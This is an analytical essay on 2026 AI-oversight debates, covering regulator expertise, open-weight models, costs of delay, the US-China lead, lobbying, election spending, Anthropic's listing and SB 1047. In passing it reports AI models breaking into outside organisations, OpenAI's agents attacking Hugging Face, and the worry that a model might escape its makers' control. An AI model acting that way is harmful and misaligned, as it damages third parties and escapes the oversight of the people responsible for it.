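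How much officials need to know also depends on the rule. They need little technical judgement to collect incident reports, and to enforce a waiting period or a cap on computing power, they mainly have to count days or chips. They need a lot to decide whether a model might escape its makers' control, since no accepted test exists. Musk's objection is therefore strong against a power to block individual models and weak against most other proposals. But the rules that demand the least judgement also delay the largest amount of harmless work.

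Governments could test Musk's claim by planting faults in several models and giving the models to officials, private evaluators and rival companies. They could then count how many faults each group found and how many it reported that did not exist.

### Who would control AI?

LeCun considers central control of AI the biggest danger. Zuckerberg expressed a similar worry on July 28, 2026, when he argued that giving everyone a "personal superintelligence" would guard against a future run by a handful of companies and governments, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. On July 24, Huang argued that open-weight models help American developers and people who defend computer networks. Marc Andreessen's investment firm has lobbied for laws that punish harmful uses of AI but don't regulate its development.

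Some people in China also want powerful AI to be widely available. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, who fears that a few companies will hold the best AI while everyone else has only weak versions. He doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the best models, so he thinks companies should supply them to everyone openly and cheaply.

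A regulator could also become too powerful. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei worries about the motives of AI but not about those of the officials who could switch it off, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The complaint is unfair to Amodei, who also distrusts governments and would make regulators follow a defined procedure, though a procedure protects people only if courts enforce it against the government that wrote it.

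The objection is strongest against licences that only a few companies can afford and against bans on open-weight models, since both would leave fewer people in control. It is much weaker against inspection, because five companies can have the same inspector and still compete, just as rival banks do. Amodei has called for tighter controls on the chips and copying methods that help China develop powerful open-weight models, but Axios noted that he had stopped short of supporting a blanket ban.

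Spreading powerful AI widely has its own danger, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Suppose 10,000 organisations use the same program and a new model makes its flaws easy to find. If 99% of them repair the program in time, attackers can still target the other 100. Defenders could use the same model to find the flaws first, and might win if they got it a few weeks early. Zuckerberg accepts that openness has limits, but his position leaves Meta to decide what they are. In a 2025 essay on personal superintelligence, he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

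Researchers could try to find out who is right by studying Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model whose performance Axios described as frontier-level when it appeared in July 2026. They could measure whether defenders using such models fix software flaws faster than attackers exploit them. If they do, wider access makes people safer, at least from hacking. That would not settle the matter for biological weapons, because defenses against them take longer to distribute than software patches.

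### What would a delay cost?

In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Andreessen wrote that slowing AI would lead to deaths, and that letting people die when AI could have saved them was "a form of murder". He is right that caution can cause deaths. After Congress tightened the rules for approving drugs in 1962, the number of new drugs each year fell by more than half. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the law had caused much of the decline and had not made new drugs noticeably better, though other researchers disputed how much of the decline was due to the law.

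Even people who want to slow AI down admit that safety measures have drawbacks. Huamani quotes Altman as saying that monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) "have significant costs". He still thinks slowing AI development is worthwhile.

All oversight imposes some burden, but the size varies enormously. Filing an incident report takes a few people a few days, while the Sanders–Casar pause would stop most frontier work. Fixed costs also fall hardest on small firms, since $5 million of testing is 0.5% of a $1 billion training budget but half of a $10 million one. That is a good reason to apply such rules only to companies at or near the frontier, as Amodei would.

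Lifland expects the waiting period in Amodei's plan to delay full automation of AI research by only about two months. If a year's delay causes 6 million deaths, a two-month delay causes 1 million. Counting only people now alive, the wait would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about 0.012 percentage points.

That estimate of the harm from delay is probably too high, because it assumes that the full benefits arrive the day the AI does. New medicines need trials, and hospitals take years to change how they work. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about how slowly people adopt AI, a two-month delay in a laboratory will barely affect patients. So it is hard to argue both that AI is an ordinary technology and that a short delay would be a catastrophe.

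Apple and Meta have both launched AI products months later in the European Union than in the United States, and they mostly blamed European privacy and competition laws. The delays are some evidence that regulation can slow releases, but they are little help in judging how burdensome safety testing would be.

### Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

The most influential objection to slowing down is that rivals would get ahead. Andreessen made this argument in 2023, and Huang told senators that "America must win the global AI competition". According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), Amodei accepts much of the argument and concedes that the need to stay ahead limits how far democracies can slow down.

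Some critics reject the whole idea of a race. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks what the United States is supposed to lead in, by how much and for how long, and why a small advantage in AI models should outweigh manufacturing, energy or alliances. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that technology companies have used the race to argue against regulation since at least 2018, when Zuckerberg warned senators that limits on work such as face recognition would put American firms behind Chinese ones. It also argues that this story may misrepresent China's aims. These are good reasons to ask for more precision, but even a short lead could matter a great deal if AI becomes as powerful as Amodei expects.

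Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, but in November he wrote that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI found a smaller gap in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026), but they compared the best open-weight models with the best closed ones from any country. Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models, so this is a useful but indirect measure of the American lead. Epoch's comparison of Chinese and American models puts the average gap at about seven months, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*.

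Both of Epoch's figures depend on release dates, but OpenAI and Anthropic often use their best models internally for months before releasing them. ChinaTalk therefore adds about two months to the seven-month figure.

Suppose American companies are 12 months from a critical level at today's speed and slow down enough to take 24. Chinese companies that are seven months behind have 19 months of progress to make. If they keep going at today's speed, they get there five months before the Americans. To arrive at the same time, they would have to slow to 19/24, or 79%, of today's speed. The table gives the same figure for other leads and for a two-year delay:

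| American lead today | Chinese speed if the US delays one year | Chinese speed if the US delays two years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months (open-weight models, Edwards and Emberson) | 67% | 44% |
| 7 months (Chinese models, Epoch AI) | 79% | 53% |
| 12 months (the top of Amodei's range) | 100% | 67% |

If the critical level is further away, Chinese companies would not have to slow as much. At 24 months away, with a seven-month American lead and a one-year delay, they would have to slow to 31/36, or 86%, of their current pace. But in almost every case, the United States can take Amodei's extra time and stay ahead only if China slows down too.

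### Why China might slow down as well

China might slow down even without an agreement, because its companies learn so much from American ones. ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. They can use methods that American companies have already proven, buy training materials more cheaply a few months later, or distil an American model, which means training their own model on its answers. If American companies release less, Chinese companies have less to learn from.

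Chips are the other part of the explanation. The Institute for Progress, a think tank cited by ChinaTalk, estimates that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which alone should put them about 13 months ahead. The institute thinks Chinese companies make up about half of that lead through distillation, which leaves a gap close to the one Epoch measured.

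We can use these figures to see roughly how long a delay the American advantage in chips would allow. Sixteen is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or four doublings, so each doubling is worth about 13/4, or 3.25, months:

- If American companies halved the computing power they use to improve their models, their advantage would fall from 16 times to eight times. The lead from chips would shrink from 13 months to just under 10.
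- To delay their progress by a full year this way, they would have to give up about 92% of that computing power. Their advantage would almost disappear.
- To delay by two years and stay level, they would need to start with about 170 times as much computing power as China.

The first of these results is encouraging for Amodei, because giving up a lot of computing power uses up a fairly small part of the lead. The other two show that this has limits. Even if nobody in China could learn from American models, today's advantage in chips would allow a delay of about one year, but not two.

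Stricter chip controls could increase that advantage. The Decoder reports that an analysis cited by Anthropic puts the total computing power of chips from Huawei, China's leading chip designer, at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If Chinese companies had to rely on Huawei alone, the 2027 figure would give the United States 50 times as much computing power, a lead of about 18 months. That estimate is generous because it compares all the chips each company makes, and Chinese companies already own many American ones. Even that lead would fall about six months short of a two-year delay.

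Amodei could get his extra time without losing the lead only if the delay were nearer one year than two, the United States kept most advanced chips out of Chinese hands, and American companies stopped most of the copying. These measures would also need time to work, because Chinese companies would keep what they have already learned. A longer delay would require China to agree to slow down.

### How tight are the controls?

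Amodei wants to stop shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China and cut off Chinese companies' remote access to data centres abroad, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He also wants stronger protection against model distillation and theft. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called chips and the tools to make them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

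Smugglers have evaded the export controls, and the US government has loosened them. In January 2026 it moved to let Nvidia sell China a powerful chip, the H200. Amodei compared this to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). Senators from both parties attacked Nvidia over smuggling at the Senate Banking Committee's December 3 hearing (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*), so Congress may tighten the rules again. In June, Feith (2026) told the same committee that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and that the gap could grow to 17 times by 2027.

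Companies have had some success against distillation. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests that hiding its models' full reasoning and flagging suspicious requests has cut the data copiers collect by 90% to 99%, but it expects attackers to find ways round these measures. Its protection is weakest for programming, because a customer has to see the code a model writes. Programming is also the skill that most helps a company automate AI research.

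A shortage of chips might also push Chinese companies to find better methods. Brookings reports that they have worked hard to get more out of limited computing power. ChinaTalk doubts this will close the gap, since a company with more chips can run more experiments, and Americans can copy Chinese discoveries too.

Huang also wants the United States to win, but he draws the opposite conclusion about chips. He told senators that the country is best served when the world builds its AI on American technology, though he agreed that Americans should get the best chips first. Selling chips abroad brings in money and makes other countries depend on American suppliers. But by the rough calculation above, sales that doubled China's computing power would shorten the American lead by about three months, which is more than the two-month delay Lifland expects from Amodei's waiting period.

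The China objection is therefore strong against a long slowdown by the United States alone, and stronger against an American pause with no end date. It is weak against most of the rules in Amodei's plan. A two-month delay is shorter than even the four-month gap that Edwards and Emberson found, and incident reports and embedded evaluators would delay a company much less.

The next few years should show how far Chinese progress depends on American progress. If American companies delay their models longer and Chinese companies still trail by about seven months, the United States can slow down at less risk than critics of a slowdown fear. If Chinese companies catch up by a month for every month of American delay, Amodei will need China's agreement to get his extra year or two.

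## Are companies that ask for rules serving themselves?

Almost everyone in the dispute over AI oversight stands to gain or lose money from the outcome. Nvidia could sell more chips if Congress accepted Jensen Huang's case for exports, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers that Dario Amodei wants to cut off from those chips. Critics accuse frontier companies of wanting rules that shut out competitors and of using warnings to advertise their products, two charges that need different evidence.

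### Capture and advertising

Regulatory capture happens when rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry rather than the public. In 1971 the economist George Stigler described the classic case, in which established firms ask for strict rules, such as licences, because newcomers will struggle to meet them. For example, a city's taxi owners might campaign to limit the number of taxis and call the limit a safety measure. An industry can also capture its regulator by getting weak rules, or by persuading officials not to enforce strong ones.

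In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues count a policy as capture only if it harms the public interest and resulted from industry influence. By this definition, lobbying for a good law isn't capture, and neither is a bad law that officials came up with on their own.

Regulatory capture is likely in AI because officials who lack expertise turn to people who have it, many of whom work for the frontier companies. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) therefore warns that lawmakers who hurry to protect the public may enable capture instead. But even *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, concedes that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. It adds that many other groups could try to influence such a regulator, including lawyers,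 media companies and schools whose work AI threatens.

Companies can also misuse the accusation of regulatory capture to avoid regulation, a tactic that a LessWrong post calls *reverse regulatory capture*. Wei and colleagues suspect some of the people who make the accusation of doing this, and their examples include Marc Andreessen and Yann LeCun.

The charge that these warnings are advertising doesn't depend on any rule. If a company says its next model might threaten humanity, an investor may conclude that the model will be very valuable. This explains vague warnings about future power better than it explains admissions of failure. Anthropic had no obvious commercial reason to announce that its models had broken into three organisations, although even a break-in can demonstrate a model's skill at hacking.

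### A test of sincerity

Nobody can read an executive's mind, but sincere concern and self-interest predict different behaviour:

| What to check | If the concern is sincere | If the company is serving itself |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the costs | The company would bear at least as much of the burden as its rivals | Most of the burden would fall on rivals and newcomers |
| Whether private lobbying matches public statements | The company asks officials for what it asks for in public | It asks for strict rules in public and weaker ones in private |
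| Whether the company accepts rules that hurt it | It supports specific bills that would cost it money or delay its products | It supports regulation in principle and opposes most actual bills |

A company's behaviour is useful evidence of its motives only if either self-interest or concern about the danger makes that behaviour much more likely than the other would. Supporting a law that would let an official cancel the company's biggest product launch is therefore better evidence than signing a statement about extinction, which reveals very little.

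Motives can also be mixed. An executive who sincerely fears AI might still prefer the safety rule that hurts competitors most. It therefore makes more sense to assess each rule a company asks for than to judge whether the company as a whole is sincere.

### OpenAI and the EU AI Act

OpenAI's public and private positions differed most clearly in Europe. In June 2023, Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, published documents that TIME obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. Sam Altman had just spent a month touring world capitals and calling for global regulation, but most of the lobbying described in the documents took place in 2022.

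The European Union was then drafting its AI Act, which puts strict duties, including human oversight, on "high-risk" systems. Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022 and said they were concerned that general-purpose systems would fall into this category. In a seven-page paper sent to officials that September, the company argued that GPT-3, a precursor to ChatGPT, was not high-risk by itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways.

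OpenAI also wanted to drop a proposed amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if it could produce text or images that people might mistake for human work. It preferred to rely on labels. It asked for exemptions for some uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions or job descriptions. It also asked for permission to update systems quickly for safety reasons without waiting for a long official assessment. A sincere company might well make that last request.

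The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. It gave the makers of powerful general models a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments, and OpenAI told TIME it had supported this new category. OpenAI got much of what it wanted, but Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar changes, so the documents do not show how much difference OpenAI made.

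The contradiction is real, but less clear-cut than the headline suggests. OpenAI sent its paper two months before it released ChatGPT and eight months before Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency, so the company may have changed its mind. It is also consistent to want licences for the most powerful future models and light rules for GPT-3.

Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, told TIME that OpenAI boasted about its safety measures but objected when lawmakers proposed making them a legal minimum. This criticism is harder to answer, because a company that already takes a precaution should lose little if the law requires it. OpenAI also opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, and by 2025 Altman was asking for a light federal framework. OpenAI's record up to then fits self-interest better than the sincere concern Altman expressed in 2023.

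### What policy experts saw in 2024

Wei and colleagues interviewed experts about industry influence on US policy in January and February 2024, before the big spending of 2026. They held 17 sessions of 40 to 60 minutes. The experts came from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, and the researchers kept their names secret so that they could speak freely. The researchers asked what policies would serve the public, what the companies wanted and how the companies tried to get it. Two of the researchers then independently sorted the answers into categories.

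Most interviewees did not think that companies had captured US AI policy. They mainly feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none at all. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, or influencing what policymakers discuss, as an important way for companies to influence policy. For instance, companies told officials that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China. Experts mentioned direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, in 13 interviews and influence over academic research in 10.

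Only three interviewees discussed companies using AI policy against competitors. One thought AI developers were not yet trying this because they had not turned their products into successful businesses. Another thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

The study is useful for learning how influence works, but not for measuring how much there is. The sample was small, and the researchers found some interviewees through personal referrals. They did not approach anyone who worked at companies that develop general-purpose models. They also showed interviewees a table of possible methods, which may have prompted some answers. The experts suggested 14 goals for AI regulation, so they would probably disagree about which policies harm the public.

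Anthropic's revenue reached $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Income Magazine's *Anthropic raportează venituri trimestriale de 17 miliarde de dolari* (2026). It is therefore no longer reasonable to argue, as it was in early 2024, that AI companies have no successful business to protect.

More recent research also suggests that companies mostly press for weaker rules. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 press articles from around the final negotiations over the EU AI Act and three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025. It found 249 cases that fitted patterns of capture, among the most common of which was the claim that regulation stifles innovation. The count depends on what journalists chose to cover, so it can't show how often the companies got their way.

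### Lobbying in Washington

Lobbyists in Washington received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Frontier companies account for a small but fast-growing share. Anthropic spent $3.1 million on federal lobbying in all of 2025 and more than $3.5 million in the first half of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

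Nvidia spent $2.15 million on lobbying from July to September 2026, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to the filings cited in *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (Infobae, 2026). Meta spent $5.9 million, about as much as all three together, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). These sums are not exactly comparable because the companies use different accounting methods. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (POGO, 2026) put the combined total for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, rather than the $5.79 million in the filings.

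Some of the topics match what the companies say in public. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026) reports that OpenAI lobbied on antitrust protection for sharing information, which would make it easier to coordinate on safety. Anthropic lobbied on export controls, which Amodei strongly supports. But Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that listing a subject does not show whether the company supports or opposes each part of a bill. For example, Anthropic listed a bill that would make data-centre developers pay their electricity costs, but the filing doesn't show which side it took.

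The federal records therefore can't show whether private lobbying matches public statements. The most useful reform would make companies disclose their position on each bill. Colorado already requires this of lobbyists who work on state legislation.

### Two election funds

AI money also went into the November 2026 elections through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts but cannot give money directly to federal candidates. Leading the Future wants one national framework instead of different rules in each state, and Public First wants stricter oversight.

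The Leading the Future network launched in August 2025 and raised $125 million by the end of the year. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million, and that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $12.5 million each in 2025. The network has separate committees for Democrats and Republicans, and a nonprofit that can run advertisements without naming its donors.

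Public First's political group raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) gives the spending and results:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
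| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Spent on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Notable winner | Jared Moskowitz, Florida | Scott Wiener, California |
| Notable loser | Darline Graham, South Carolina | Alex Bores, New York |

Bores wrote New York's AI safety law and was Leading the Future's main target. He lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June, even though Public First spent almost twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future spent opposing him. The candidates Public First backed who won in November included Wiener and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who both wrote major state AI laws.

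Leading the Future's 41 wins make it look much more successful than it was, because many of its candidates were in safe seats. Most of its candidates in close races lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Graham lost a heavily Republican state despite more than $4 million from committees tied to the network. Public First can't take full credit for its winners either, because Democrats did well across the country. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reported that both networks largely stayed out of the general election after fighting over the primaries.

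Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". But Anthropic gave Public First about $40 million to help elect people who want to regulate Anthropic. That is hard to explain as ordinary lobbying for weak rules. It is easier to explain as regulatory capture of the kind Stigler described, if the rules would hurt Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic. The donation was also small for Anthropic, at about 0.1% of its revenue for the first nine months of the year.

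OpenAI's position is harder to interpret, because Brockman gave his own money. Leading the Future's aim of a single national framework is consistent with what Altman told the Senate in 2025. But Brockman's record is awkward, because he funded a campaign against the author of a state safety law and then called for limits on superintelligence in November 2026. In September, he backed out of giving Leading the Future another $25 million, according to a New York Times report that the Daily Caller News Foundation cites. He may have changed his mind about regulation, or only about whether the network would succeed.

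### Anthropic's stock market listing

Anthropic's stock market listing on November 19, 2026 gave critics a new reason to distrust Amodei's warnings. The company's seven founders sold more than 23 million shares at $83 each, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), so they received at least $1.9 billion. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that they still owned about 10% of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at that price. If fear of AI raised the share price by 1%, their remaining stake would gain about $1.5 billion.

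The dates only weakly support this suspicion. Amodei published his September essay about a month before Anthropic announced its plans to go public, but he had been giving similar warnings for years. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it was not developing AI safely, before Anthropic had anything to sell. His next essay appeared on November 30, 11 days after the listing, too late to affect the price the founders received. US securities rules discourage executives from promoting a company while it is selling shares, which may explain why he waited.

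Share prices reveal little about the effect of the warnings. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that investors valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October but had lowered their estimates to around $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion by early November. The drop followed a briefing on the company's finances and a sharp fall in technology shares. Anthropic warned in its prospectus, which describes the company to investors, that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than oversight. But the prospectus contained more than 90 pages of risks of all kinds, and a company can be sued for leaving out an important one, so even an insincere company would have included the warning.

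The prospectus contains better evidence about Anthropic's incentives. The company has agreed to spend $895.4 billion, almost all of it on computing power and infrastructure, according to Income Magazine. That equals more than 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate of about $17 billion a quarter. Anthropic therefore needs to grow enormously, and a long slowdown that prevented this could ruin it. This risk makes Amodei's call for a slowdown more impressive, but it also gives him a strong reason to prefer a mild one.

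Investors will now react publicly whenever Anthropic gives up money for safety. Its share price rose on the day it announced its latest training delay. The company will face a harder test if a delay makes the price fall and shareholders demand that it go faster.

### Who would pay for Anthropic's rules?

Amodei's proposals differ in whom they would burden. Export controls and measures against copying would mainly burden Chinese companies. Some of these companies give away models that compete with Anthropic's, so a self-interested Anthropic would support these measures. But Anthropic has also accepted some losses. In 2025 it stopped serving Chinese-owned companies, which it said cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

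Amodei's testing and blocking rules would apply to Anthropic as much as to OpenAI. A company might support such rules because it already follows them and wants to impose the same expense on its competitors, as one of the experts told Wei and colleagues. But Amodei is asking for a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days. He also wants officials to have the power to block a model, and no company can already be following a rule like that. In June, according to Axios, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic that took its models offline, so Amodei had seen what such power could do to his business when he asked for it in November.

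The effect of a general slowdown on these companies is less clear. If every frontier company had to develop new models more slowly, each could keep selling its existing models and spend less on replacing them. That could raise profits, as an agreement between competitors to stop improving their products might. It would hurt Anthropic only if the company expected to pull ahead in a faster race, and outsiders do not know whether it does.

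The rules Amodei proposes would exempt small firms and mainly burden frontier companies such as his own. That answers the charge that they would crush start-ups in general, but it is a weaker defense when a well-funded newcomer wants to compete at the frontier.

Waiting for approval could cost a newcomer more than the tests themselves. If the tests cost $20 million, and the newcomer spends $100 million a month on staff and computers, a three-month wait costs it $300 million, or 15 times as much as the tests. An established company would also have to wait, but it could cover its expenses by selling its older models. The expert who thought the cost of training made regulatory barriers irrelevant has a point about testing costs, which matter little to a newcomer that already has to spend $1 billion on training.

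Fixed costs are therefore a smaller barrier than delay. Congress could reduce both by paying for a newcomer's first tests and giving regulators enough staff to finish them quickly. As chips improve, lawmakers would also have to revise any threshold based on computing power, or a rule for today's largest companies would gradually cover much smaller ones.

### Why a motive does not settle the question

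Amodei's shares give him a financial motive for what he says about AI. That is a reason to check his claims against independent evidence, but it doesn't make them false.

A short calculation shows how much difference a motive can make. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a danger is real, and then a company warns about it:

- If the company would give the warning 90% of the time whether or not the danger was real, the warning is worthless as evidence. The chance stays at 20%.
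- If the company would give it 90% of the time when the danger was real but only 45% of the time when it was not, the chance rises to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.36), or about 33%.

Someone who suspects a company's motives may have reason to ignore its warning, but normally has no reason to think the danger less likely than before the warning. That would make sense only if the company were more likely to give the warning when there was no danger than when there was.

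A useful precedent is the chemical company DuPont, which was the largest maker of CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer. It resisted limits on CFCs for years, then began to support international limits in 1986, while it was developing substitutes it could sell. Historians still argue about how much profit influenced the change. Whatever DuPont's motives, scientists had established independently of the company that the damage to the ozone layer was real.

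Outsiders can check some claims about AI, as Hjalmar Wijk and his colleagues did after the Hugging Face attack. They have no comparable way to check Amodei's forecast that powerful AI may be a year or two away, so his financial interest matters more there. The same standard applies to his opponents. Andreessen profits when AI companies grow without restrictions, but his argument that delaying AI causes deaths still needs an answer.

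Motives matter most when lawmakers write the details of a rule, because even a real danger can be an excuse for a law that favours one company. Congress could adopt Amodei's tests but also give newcomers public money and make regulators wait a few years before taking jobs at companies they inspected. If Anthropic lobbied against those additions, its critics would have much better evidence of self-interest than they have now.

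## How do leaders' warnings and quarrels affect the debate and the public?

Within weeks of each of four public disputes between AI leaders since 2024, someone rewrote a bill, matched a promise or clarified a position. It is often hard to tell whether the dispute was the reason.

### California's SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In its final form, the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. It would have required developers to follow a written safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The state could have sued a company whose carelessness led to a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage.

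The bill divided people one might expect to agree. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, while Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI scientist at Stanford, opposed it. Li argued that it would hurt open-weight models and university research. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed it, and OpenAI said Congress should make such rules. Elon Musk backed the bill, though he called it a tough decision and his own company would have been covered. More than 100 current and former employees of frontier AI companies backed it too. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House and a Democrat like the bill's sponsor, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed".

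Anthropic at first offered to support the bill only if Wiener changed it. The company objected to a planned state agency and to letting the attorney general sue before any harm had happened. Wiener accepted much of what the company wanted in August, and Dario Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". The changes to the bill are the best-documented effect in any of the four disputes, because anyone can compare the two versions. They weakened the bill but did not win over OpenAI, Google or Meta.

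Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. He wrote that it could give the public "a false sense of security", because it ignored smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to large models even when people used them for basic tasks. But he agreed with Wiener that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe.

Newsom's point about small models is a weak reason for a veto, since rules for large models can be useful without covering small ones. It supports regulating more models, which most of the bill's opponents would have liked even less. His other objection is better, because the harm a model can do depends partly on how people use it.

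Newsom could have found expert support for either decision, since famous scientists were on both sides. He vetoed the bill and asked Li, one of its best-known critics, to help the state design new safeguards. That doesn't prove the quarrel caused the veto, because the companies had also lobbied hard, and Newsom noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

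### The statements of July and August 2026

Company leaders published several competing plans in the second half of July 2026. One was the July 24 letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among its signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. They argued that relying on a few closed models is risky because those models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. Willison credits Microsoft with organising the letter, while Axios credits Jensen Huang.

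Anthropic did not sign the letter. It replied three days later that it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", but that it wanted a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations". The letter had asked policymakers not to confuse distillation with theft. So the two sides disagreed less about whether open-weight models should be legal than about how far companies may copy each other's work, which is a much narrower question for lawmakers to settle.

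The employees' request for tools to slow AI development came out on July 28. The next day, Sam Altman told reporters on Capitol Hill that OpenAI researchers had helped shape it. Axios reported that he had talked to the White House about building such tools, and that he wanted the government, rather than any company, to decide when to use them. OpenAI, which sells closed models, had therefore backed both the open-weight letter and the employees' request.

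The statements probably affected what officials discussed more than whether they acted. The Trump administration was already close to announcing a voluntary process for reviewing frontier models, and the plans were meant to influence which risks it would cover. AI was also moving up the agenda because OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems, and because the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 had just appeared.

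### The days after Amodei's September essay

Most of Amodei's rivals responded publicly within days to his call to slow AI development. Huamani collected their answers. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis thought the direction was correct but the details needed work. Satya Nadella liked the idea of embedded evaluators but didn't want a handful of companies to control the effort. He asked for universities and other countries to take part. Mustafa Suleyman shared the aim of developing AI safely but thought Anthropic made the risks worse by treating Claude too much like a person.

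Only Altman matched a specific commitment, by promising that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg and Huang rejected a coordinated slowdown.

Amodei's pledge put more pressure on his rivals than his general argument did. Any executive can agree that companies should develop AI more carefully, and nobody can easily check whether they mean it. But a question such as "Will you let inspectors in?" has a yes or no answer, so reporters could see who avoided it.

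But OpenAI may have been ready to agree anyway. A few days before the essay came out, it had called for mandatory national safety requirements, including independent assessments. It also particularly needed to reassure the public, because its agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier.

The refusals may have mattered more to politicians. *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026) described a growing rift in the industry and reported experts' fears that time to regulate was running out before the midterm elections. Members of Congress who preferred to wait could now quote Huang or Zuckerberg, and those who wanted a law could quote Amodei. This effect is plausible, but nobody has documented it.

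### Should people hand decisions to superintelligent AI?

The November dispute was about what people should let AI do even if it is safe. Altman called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea" at a New York Times conference that month, according to Castro. Musk expects something like it to happen. He has repeated his forecast that people will become "like pet Labradors" to a superintelligence, but he also backs technology to connect human brains to computers to help people keep up.

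Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, joined the debate on November 22. Days earlier, a mathematician at Anthropic had claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, with Claude's help. Common Dreams reported that the claim was still unverified, but Wang treated it as a sign that superintelligence was arriving. He argued that AI now has the intelligence to far surpass people in every field, and that the remaining gaps are practical, such as specialist know-how and experiments. Even a correct proof would be weak evidence for his view, because mathematicians can check a proof line by line, while feedback in most other work is slower and less clear.

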